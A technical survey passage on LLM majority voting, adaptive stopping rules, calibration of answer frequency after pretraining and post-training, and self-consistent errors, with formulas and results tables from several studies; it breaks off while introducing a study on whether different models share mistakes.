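A few samples per question can show whether voting will help, if the correct answers are known. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of single calls. The first is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. The second has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and a majority vote of three calls raises its accuracy to 78.4%. One call per question isn't enough to distinguish the two models. With two calls per question, the first model is never right once and wrong once, while the second is on 42% of questions.

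Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, develops this into a test for yes-or-no tasks. Let $Q$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The average of $Q$, written $\mu$, is the single-call accuracy. The share of questions with both calls right is the average of $Q^2$, written $\nu$, and the share with exactly one right is $2(\mu-\nu)$. A vote of three is right with probability $3Q^2-2Q^3$, so its accuracy also depends on the average of $Q^3$. Two calls don't measure that average, but they confine it to a range, which gives a worst case and a best case for the vote. The worst case beats a single call exactly when

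$$P(\text{exactly one right}) > 2\,P(\text{both wrong})$$

If a model answers a question twice and is right exactly once, that suggests an error that voting might correct. Two wrong answers usually suggest a stable error, though a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly also produces two wrong answers a quarter of the time.

Liu tried this on two tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

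| Setting | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Gain from three votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, temperature 2.0 | 2,868 | 2,310 | 966 | at least 0.70; observed 3.22 |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI, reworded prompts, temperature 2.0 | 3,665 | 1,770 | 709 | at least 0.72; observed 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI, temperature 0.2 | 6,869 | 51 | 1,272 | at most 0.46 |

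The limits in the last column allow for sampling error. The observed gains come from a third call on 1,024 of the questions. Qwen's errors are almost all stable, since its two calls differed on 0.6% of questions and three votes can't change accuracy by more than half the disagreement rate.

The gain from voting is measured against single calls in the same setup, which may themselves be inaccurate. The Phi-4-mini setup used a new wording of the question for each call and scored 81.2% with three votes, while one call with the plain wording scored 84.3% on the same questions. Higher temperature also makes single calls less accurate, which leaves more errors for voting to correct. On QQP, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered its single-call accuracy and increased its five-vote gain from −0.06 to +2.57 points.

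Two calls per question provide much less information about the accuracy of large votes than about that of small ones. If single-call accuracy is 50% and the correlation between the two results is 0.2, the possible accuracies of a three-vote majority span 8 points, while those of an unlimited vote span 80. The accuracy of an unlimited vote depends on how many questions have just above or just below an even chance of being answered correctly, and two calls barely constrain that number.

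For open-ended questions, the result of a vote also depends on how often the wrong answers agree. If a model is right in 40% of samples, the correct answer wins when the errors are scattered and loses when they are all the same, but a record of only right and wrong responses is identical in both cases. Liu's worst case still holds, since an answer with more than half the samples always wins, but the best case doesn't. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) computes the full range of outcomes that such incomplete records allow. It also shows that anyone who saves the count of every answer can calculate the exact accuracy of smaller votes from the same pool.

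### Why a whole test improves slowly

On a single question, finite-sample variation shrinks exponentially. Averaged over a test, it shrinks much more slowly, because a few nearly tied questions remain unsettled long after the rest. Feng and colleagues derive the rate. Let $r = (\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$ be the speed at which a question settles. If the difference $\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}$ is spread fairly evenly near zero, its square has a density proportional to $r^{-1/2}$ there, and the average error for large $m$ is proportional to

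$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rm}\, r^{-1/2}\,dr \;\propto\; m^{-1/2}$$

Halving the remaining error then takes four times as many samples. A test with fewer near-ties would improve faster.

The calculation covers only questions whose population majority is right, and on those Feng and colleagues observed a clear power law. On complete tests with open-ended answers, the error still fell steadily toward its limit. On complete multiple-choice tests, it often fell and then rose, or rose and then fell, because some questions converged on right answers and others on wrong ones. Feng and colleagues suspect that a short list of options concentrates the errors, making the population majority wrong on more questions.

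### Stopping when the leader is clear

Since most questions settle quickly and a few take hundreds of samples, a fixed number wastes effort on the easy ones. Adaptive Self-Consistency (ASC), a method from 2023, draws one sample at a time and looks only at the two highest counts, $n_1$ and $n_2$. It starts from a uniform prior on how the two answers divide their combined share, and computes the probability that the runner-up is really the more common one:

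$$P(p_1 < p_2) = \int_0^{1/2} \text{Beta}(x;\, n_1+1,\, n_2+1)\,dx$$

Sampling stops when the estimated probability that the second most common answer is actually more likely than the leading one falls below a threshold. If the first four samples all match, this probability is 3.1%, low enough to stop at a threshold of 5%. If the top two answers have appeared 28 and 18 times, it is about 7%, so sampling continues.

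*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) saves samples by using the typical shape of the answer distribution on earlier questions. If we knew that the top two answers had shares of exactly 28/64 and 18/64, but not which answer had which, each sample in A's lead would multiply the odds that A is the more frequent answer by 28/18, or about 1.56. A lead of 10 would make those odds about 80 to 1. ASC gets only about 13 to 1 from the same counts because it has to allow for the possibility that the two answers are nearly tied.

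Computing the exact probability requires checking every way of matching observed answers to ranks, which is impractical when there are many answers. Huang and colleagues prove that tracking the two highest counts and pooling the rest loses nothing in the limit of very high confidence, provided the shape is known. Tracking only the highest count can fail badly when the shape is uncertain, because an answer with half the samples could have a closest rival with 10% or 48% of them, and the highest count is the same in both cases.

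Komiyama and colleagues decide when to stop sampling without using data from earlier questions. Their prior reserves some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet, and they stop when the evidence that the most frequent answer so far is the population majority passes a set level. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, shares one sampling budget across a whole test and gives each new sample to a question whose leading answer is still in doubt.

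| Method and test | Average samples per question | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, three models, 99% target | 5.1 to 9.1 | 7.6 to 12.0 for ASC |
| Komiyama and colleagues, MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B | about 3 | 10 fixed samples, same accuracy |
| Same test, stricter stopping | about 10 | 100 fixed samples, same accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues, six model and test pairs, temperature 0.8 | 6 to 26 | 64 fixed samples, same error |
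| Same pairs, temperature 1.0 | 8 to 49 | 64 fixed samples, same error |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ. Huang and colleagues' 23% to 32% is on top of what ASC already saves. Feng and colleagues' headline figure of 6.8 times fewer samples applies at temperature 0.8, and at 1.0 the average was 3 to 4 times fewer. They tested only questions whose population majority is right. Komiyama and colleagues' saving in generated text was smaller than their saving in samples, because sampling tends to stop early on easy questions with short responses. Stopping rules can also weight each sample by the model's confidence in it. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports about 70% less computation than ordinary voting on GSM8K with the small model Gemma-3-4B.

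All of these rules estimate the population majority, so they share its bias. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) makes this objection to methods that only cut the number of samples. Huang and colleagues suggest that early stopping sometimes scored slightly higher than ASC because it occasionally happened to return a correct runner-up. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the population majority was right 87.6% of the time, and one of the top two answers was right 93.3% of the time.

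Early stopping is also a poor way to measure frequency. Four matching samples out of four give a frequency of 100%, but an answer with a true share of 70% produces such a run 24% of the time. With a 95% target, Huang and colleagues' rule stopped after a single sample on CommonsenseQA for two of the three models, because one sample matched the population majority more than 95% of the time. One sample is enough to choose an answer, but it gives every answer a frequency of 100%, so frequency can't be used to tell reliable answers from doubtful ones. Estimating the chance of correctness from a curve like those for MATH-500 requires the same fixed number of samples used to produce the curve.

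## Why frequency tracks correctness, and how training and reasoning change it

The simplest explanation for why frequency tracks correctness is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two valid derivations must end at the same number, while a dropped sign and a misread condition usually lead to different numbers, so right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Wang and colleagues relied on this hypothesis when they introduced voting in 2022.

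Answer frequency is a better guide to correctness when a model's mistakes scatter across many wrong answers. Suppose a model is right in a share $p$ of its samples and its mistakes spread evenly over $m$ wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one whenever $p > 1/(m+1)$. That threshold is about 9% with ten wrong answers and rises to 50% with only one.

Agreement between samples depends on scattering too. Two samples that match are right with probability

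$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/m}$$

If a model is right 30% of the time, two independent samples that match are right 65% of the time when its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. When there is only one possible wrong answer, matching samples are right only 16% of the time, so agreement is evidence against the answer.

For some models, an answer that appears in 70% of the samples is correct roughly 70% of the time. Scattering doesn't explain this match, only why frequent answers are correct more often than rare ones.

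### Calibration as a by-product of learning to predict text

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, trace the link between answer frequency and correctness to how models learn. They first group a model's possible responses by meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group, whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. This turns the language model into a classifier that gives each answer a probability. The top group's probability is the share of responses that the majority answer would have with unlimited samples. The model is calibrated if, among questions where the majority answer has a given share, that answer is correct in the same proportion of cases.

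Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on questions where the top group has a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could then easily improve without learning anything about the individual questions. Multiplying the probability of every response in the top group by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one, lowers the top group to 60% and reduces the average loss on these questions by 0.023.

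The same works for any mismatch. Let $c$ be the probability of the top group and $a$ the proportion of such questions on which it is right. Multiplying the group's probability by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling changes the average loss by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident ($c > a$), a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident ($c < a$), a slightly positive $\tau$ does. When $c = a$, no adjustment helps, because the curve is convex. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's majority shares are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a separate $\tau$ for each level of confidence, would reduce its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments could reduce its loss only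 slightly.

So far this says nothing about real models, since a real model might have left the improvement unused. Whether pretraining finds it depends on how hard it is to learn, and there is a complication. A language model writes one token at a time and never outputs the probability of a whole group. To make a Paris-type answer less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, then the second, and so on. The adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ is proportional to

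$$p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\left[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\right]$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $g_i$ is the chance that a response beginning with the tokens up to $z_i$ will end in the top group. The right $\tau$ depends on $g_0$, the same chance before the first token. The adjustment is therefore easy for a model that can predict, before it starts writing and all the way through, where its own response will end up. It doesn't need to know the correct answer.

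### Which steps are proved

Only the equivalence between calibration and the lack of an easy improvement has a full proof. For the token-by-token step, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and the values of $g$. This makes the adjustment simple to represent, but training might still fail to find it. The claim that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement is an assumption, though an earlier theorem supports it for an idealized training process that always finds the best network of a given size.

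The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. As described earlier, a panel's vote shares overstated its accuracy on that benchmark.

Answer counts have two further limits. First, the argument covers only the majority answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all the answers at once would take a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn, so there is no reason to expect a runner-up with 28% of the samples to be right 28% of the time. Second, calibration is an average over questions. A calibrated model can give the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples to some questions, as long as it is right on nine out of ten questions where its majority is that large. Calibration limits how often this happens but doesn't identify the questions where it does.

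### More than 650 evaluations

If the theory is correct, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. There is no reason to expect calibration from models trained on rewards or human preferences, because that training doesn't minimize the same loss. There is also no reason to expect it from models that write out their reasoning first (chain of thought), because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

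Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), with up to 10,000 questions from each. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for math only, after written reasoning. The models answered each question 50 times at temperature 1.

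| | Direct answer | Written reasoning, GSM8K | Written reasoning, OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Majority share close to accuracy | Share too low | Share too low |
| Post-trained models | Share often too high | Share too low | Share too high |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation, even those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks in BIG-Bench, a large benchmark. That study used the probabilities models gave to answer options, not repeated sampling.

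The temperature of 1 matters because the theory is about the model's unmodified probabilities. A base model that is calibrated at temperature 1 would tend to have majority shares that are too high at 0.6 or 0.7, because its samples concentrate on fewer answers at those temperatures.

Comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first is the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which uses the same loss as pretraining. The third had the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version also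 had more training in total.

The most direct test measured how well a model can predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues took the 50 final answers that a Qwen2.5 base model gave to each GSM8K question, right or wrong. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior, to produce those answers directly from the question. On 2,000 questions not used in training, they measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's own. Across 15 combinations of five model sizes and three response styles, calibration error was larger where the two distributions were further apart.

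I would expect much of that correlation from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers alone, and the two differ in more than predictability.

The exception is the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which was badly calibrated and hard to predict even when it answered in plain sentences. This is better evidence for the theory because the model did not write out any reasoning, but it is only one data point.

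### Right answers with modest majorities

The GSM8K result with written reasoning is the most useful of these for interpreting answer counts. The base models' majority answers were nearly always right, even though their shares of the sampled answers were well below 100%.

This happens because wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 45% of its samples, and the other 55% are spread over dozens of different wrong answers. The right answer is easily the most common. If every question in the set is like this, every majority answer has a 45% share and is right, so treating the share as the chance that the majority answer is right greatly underestimates its accuracy. The 45% is the chance that one more sample would be right. According to the theory, this gap doesn't arise when a base model answers directly, because its majority share matches the accuracy of the majority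 answer.

Some arithmetic shows when majority shares must be too low on average. Let $P$ be the average pass@1 on a test, $A$ the proportion of questions with a right majority answer, and $\bar{S}$ the average majority share. Where the majority answer is right, its share equals the share of right samples. Where it is wrong, its share is at least as large as that of the right answer, and larger by 100 percentage points at most. Therefore

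$$P \le \bar{S} \le P + (1 - A)$$

As the previous section reported, GPT-OSS-20B scores about 76% on AIME 2025 with one sample and an estimated 90% with unlimited voting. By the inequality, its average majority share must lie between about 76% and 86%, which is 4 to 14 points below the accuracy of its majority answers. So the pattern isn't limited to base models or grade-school problems. The inequality also implies that the average share can be lower than the accuracy of majority answers only where voting beats a single sample.

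Other hard tests show the opposite error. Ding gave GPT-4.1 mini the same questions with a plain prompt and with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Test and prompt | Average majority share | Majority answers right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, plain | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond, step by step | 79% | 58% | 21 points |
| AIME, plain | 58% | 36% | 22 points |
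| AIME, step by step | 61% | 44% | 17 points |

Reasoning raised accuracy more than it raised agreement, as it seems to have done for the base models. But here the shares started out much too high, so the change improved calibration. Ranking improved less. The correlation between share and correctness hardly changed on AIME. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 0.26 to 0.38, though the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

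A middle frequency therefore has no fixed meaning once a model reasons in writing. On GSM8K, a base model's modest majority is almost certainly right. On AIME, the larger GPT-4.1 had an average majority share of 46%, and its majority answers were right 17% of the time. (Many of its confident failures on AIME had no readable answer at all, which Ding counts as wrong.)

### What post-training does to the signal

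Post-training causes overconfidence, and it also makes agreement among responses worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2-7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They measured how much 12 responses to each question varied in meaning, and how often a wrong answer came with more variation than a right one, which would be 50% by chance.

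| | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Spreading the 12 responses over six wordings of the question made almost no difference to the base model, but it recovered about half of what the chat model had lost. This is probably because the chat model settles on one answer for each wording, but not always the same answer across wordings, so repeating a single prompt hides some of its uncertainty. The models are from 2023, and the test covers only ranking, although Cox and colleagues call it calibration.

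Answer frequency still helps rank answers by correctness after post-training, even where it is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Zollo and colleagues tested whether base-model probabilities could make up for any damage post-training does to confidence. Across five Qwen3 models, the probability that the base version gave to the post-trained version's final answer ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 46% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Using the probability of the complete response lowered this to 34% to 43%. Agreement among 100 samples from the post-trained model ranked them correctly 81% to 85% of the time.

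The type of post-training also affects when a model's confidence within a single response is informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, confidence is informative only once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the smaller model's own responses, confidence is useful early on but can later become misleading, with higher confidence accompanying more errors. These findings concern token probabilities rather than answer counts, but they fit the idea that a reasoning model can't predict its answer at the start.

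### Larger models and reasoning models

In an early test on large commercial models, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, put each question to several OpenAI models 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and the larger model was better calibrated than its "mini" version in both pairs tested. For o1-preview, a post-trained model that reasons before it answers, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so neither post-training nor reasoning always ruins calibration. One possible reason is that reasoning adds little to a question like who won a given prize, so the model's answer is fairly predictable from the start.

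Ding found the reverse for GPT-4.1, which was overconfident on GPQA Diamond. In a rerun on 48 of the questions with 20 samples each, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1 had a higher average majority share, at 89% against 82%. A small check on Anthropic's models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average share of 94% and was right on 58% of the 48 questions, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%, and agreement among its answers was a better guide to correctness.

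The Claude result is weak evidence. Ding took only ten samples per question and could not control the temperature, and some GPQA answer keys may have errors, which would cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. The score of 58% is also low for a model of that generation, so something in the setup may have lowered it. And because these comparisons involve models of different sizes, they can't show that post-training caused the overconfidence.

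Zollo and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 reasoning models show how much the choice of questions matters. The table averages over five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and its measure of the gap gives extra weight to large deviations.

| Questions | Accuracy | Gap between frequency and accuracy | Right answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 91% | 3.7 points | 80% |
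| PolyMath (math in eight languages) | 85% | 6.4 points | 90% |
| SciQ (science) | 61% | 16.8 points | 82% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 49% | 12.3 points | 89% |
| WebQuestions (search queries) | 38% | 20.4 points | 72% |

High accuracy helps keep the gap on GSM8K small. A model with the accuracies in the table that gave the same answer to a question in every sample would have a gap of 9 points on GSM8K and 62 on WebQuestions. Calibration is separate from ranking. On TriviaQA, frequencies were off by 12 points but ranked answers better than they did on GSM8K. The smallest of the five models was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 8 points, against 12 to 14 for the others.

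### Training agreement to follow correctness

If agreement between samples is a sign of correctness only when wrong answers differ from each other, a developer could train a model to vary its wrong answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this. It typically gives a right sample a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whether or not the wrong samples agree, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer without any extra penalty.

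Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second reward. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), draws eight samples per question. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if sample $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_j$ be the proportion of the other seven samples that agree with it. The total reward is

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[Q_j\,a_j + (1-Q_j)(1-a_j)\right]$$

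Correct samples get a higher reward the more they agree with the others, and wrong samples get a higher reward the more they disagree. Suppose three of eight samples are correct, three share the same wrong answer, and two have different wrong answers that no other sample gives. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward is 1.29 for each correct sample, 0.71 for each sample with the shared wrong answer, and 1.00 for each of the other two. The average is 1.00. Training makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so the correct answer becomes more frequent, the shared wrong answer becomes less frequent, and the other two stay about the same.

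The second reward can't work alone, because a model can earn it by being wrong in a different way every time. When Yu, Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on it without the first reward, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. They therefore start $\lambda$ at 0.8 and raise it to 1.2 as right samples become more common. Late in training, when $\lambda = 1.2$, an isolated mistake earns a higher reward than a right answer the model seldom finds. The mistake earns 1.20, while a right answer earns 1.00 if it appears once in eight samples and 1.17 if it appears twice.

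The main experiment trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets. All three had already gone through instruction training, so none was a base model.

| Model | Measure | Before | Correctness reward only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calibration gap | 17.3 points | 18.6 | 10.8 |
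| | Right ranked above wrong | 74.7% | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Calibration gap | 25.9 points | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| | Right ranked above wrong | 78.8% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Calibration gap | 20.1 points | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| | Right ranked above wrong | 74.3% | 74.8% | 80.5% |

CSR improved both measures for every model and lowered average accuracy by at most 2 points compared with the correctness reward alone. The gains also held under nearly every other way of computing confidence from the same samples. Surprisingly, the correctness reward alone changed the gap by at most 1.3 points (middle column), despite the paper's argument that such a reward harms calibration.

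The confidence in this table is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, rather than the majority share. It equals one half when two answers are equally common and never exceeds the majority share. The ranking measure also favors agreement, because it counts a question as right only if at least half of its 16 samples are right, so a right answer that wins the vote with 40% counts as a failure. That rule raises the ranking scores in all three columns, and it would hide the GSM8K pattern of right answers with modest majorities. CSR needs questions with known answers for training, and Yu, Niu and colleagues tested it only on short factual answers, so it may work differently on mathematics with long written reasoning.

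## Frequent wrong answers and rare correct ones

A model can give the same wrong answer to one question in every sample, and give the right answer to another in only one of 64 samples. Drawing more samples fixes neither problem.

### Errors repeated in every sample

A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors by taking a model's greedy response and drawing 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses were wrong and meant the same thing, and inconsistent if any response differed. This test is strict, since a wrong answer that the model gives with 90% probability would appear in all 15 random samples only 21% of the time.

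Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors by nine instruction-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

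Some self-consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, a better model will contradict it more consistently, which looks like a self-consistent error that persists as models improve. Tan and colleagues checked 300 grading decisions by hand and disagreed with one, but that tests the grading and not necessarily the keys.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found many consistent errors in two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. They changed the question in ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, rather than sampling one prompt repeatedly. They then compared the original answer with the answers to three variants of each kind. A score of 1 means all the answers matched.

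| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency was a useful sign of correctness. The high-consistency group contained 60% of all errors, which the paper emphasizes, but it also contained 90% of all answers, and its error rate was about a sixth of the other group's. Consistency can't identify the 5.8% that were consistent but wrong, and in 78% of those cases the original and all three variants produced the same wrong answer.

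### Why agreement scores miss them

Researchers usually measure error detection with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure used in earlier sections. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

Semantic entropy, a common uncertainty score, groups a question's responses by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Write $H_w$ for the entropy of a random wrong answer and $H_r$ for that of a random right one. Then

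$$\text{AUROC} = P(H_w > H_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(H_w = H_r)$$

If every wrong answer is a self-consistent error, $H_w$ is always zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the first term is also zero, and the AUROC is half the share of right answers that were unanimous. It therefore can't exceed 50%, however many samples are drawn. If 80% of right answers were unanimous, for example, the AUROC is 40%.

Tan and colleagues measured the AUROC of several methods separately for the two kinds of error. The table shows their results, averaged over both sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

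| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 46% | 88% |
| Average token probability | 56% | 75% |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 66% | 79% |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 75% | 89% |
| The same, with a second model | 83% | 92% |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 81% | 91% |
| The same, with a second model | 86% | 94% |

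The first row follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. (Semantic entropy used ten samples and the definition used fifteen, which may be why two of the eight underlying values are slightly above 50%.) The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't imply that token probabilities or the model's evaluation of its own answer will fail. These methods also did much worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble correct answers in more than frequency.

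The overall AUROC on a mixed set of errors is the average of the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 46% on self-consistent errors and 88% on inconsistent ones. If self-consistent errors are 20% of the total, the overall figure is 80%. If they are 60%, it is 63%. Agreement can therefore become a worse guide as a model improves, because the model no longer makes the errors that agreement could be used to detect. This may partly explain why Ding found agreement less informative for GPT-4.1 than for its smaller version, though the two were about equally accurate there.

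### Asking a second model

The probes in the table are small classifiers that predict whether an answer is wrong from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Tan and colleagues' *cross-model probe* adds a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's response but doesn't write an answer of its own. A second classifier scores the verifier's hidden states, and the two scores are combined as

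$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on separate validation questions. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC by 8 points for probes trained on the other question set and by 6 for those trained on the same one.

Tan and colleagues reasoned that a second model should help because different models rarely share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But a comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ suggests that the second model's size matters at least as much as its difference from the model being checked. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 82.5%. A probe on Llama 3.1-70B alone scored 87.4%, and combining the two added only half a point. Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as the model being checked, scored 86.9% alone. Much of the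 gain may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge. The method also needs questions with known answers to train the probes.

### High agreement on multiple-choice questions

High agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on multiple-choice questions, because a model can favor an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Ding tested this with 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models tended to avoid the letter D, which received about 16% of the votes regardless of which option was listed there.

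Shuffling the options also seemed to lower accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though the intervals overlap with so few questions. A majority answer that changes when the options are reordered is poor evidence of correctness, and resampling the original prompt would never reveal this. But option position doesn't explain all consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues also reordered options, and every high-consistency error in that condition persisted.

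Written reasoning can make wrong choices look more certain. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They recorded the probability each model gave to the option letter it chose. Reasoning raised this probability for both right and wrong choices, but more for wrong ones. For Llama 3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 to 28 points. For GPT-4o, it fell from 13 to 11 because accuracy also rose. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, reasoning widened the gap for all seven models.

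This is a different quantity from answer frequency. By the time a model writes the letter, it has already written an argument for it. The letter's probability is therefore conditional on that argument, while frequency averages over all the arguments the model might have written:

$$f(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,p(a \mid c)$$

where $c$ is a chain of reasoning. If half of the chains argue for B and half for C, the model can give its chosen letter a probability of 99% every time, while each answer has a frequency of only 50%. Fu and colleagues' result shows that reasoning raises $p(a \mid c)$. It doesn't show that different chains agree more often.

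Althoubi used eight samples per question from Qwen3 models to calculate the chance that two wrong samples gave the same answer. These models can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so both conditions use the same weights.

| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
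| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it. The effect also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions both versions got wrong at least twice. This suggests that the increase did not arise only because models with reasoning answered the easy questions correctly, leaving those that tend to draw the same wrong answer.

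Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled, so voting recovered about the same fraction of the remaining errors on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. A reasoning model will produce fewer wrong majorities, but more of its samples will probably agree on each one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

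In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue that an answer several models give is not much more reliable than one a single model repeats, because different models make similar mistakes. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four sources: 100 reading questions (BoolQ), 100 common-sense questions (Com2Sense), 100 forecasts of events after the models' training, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures.

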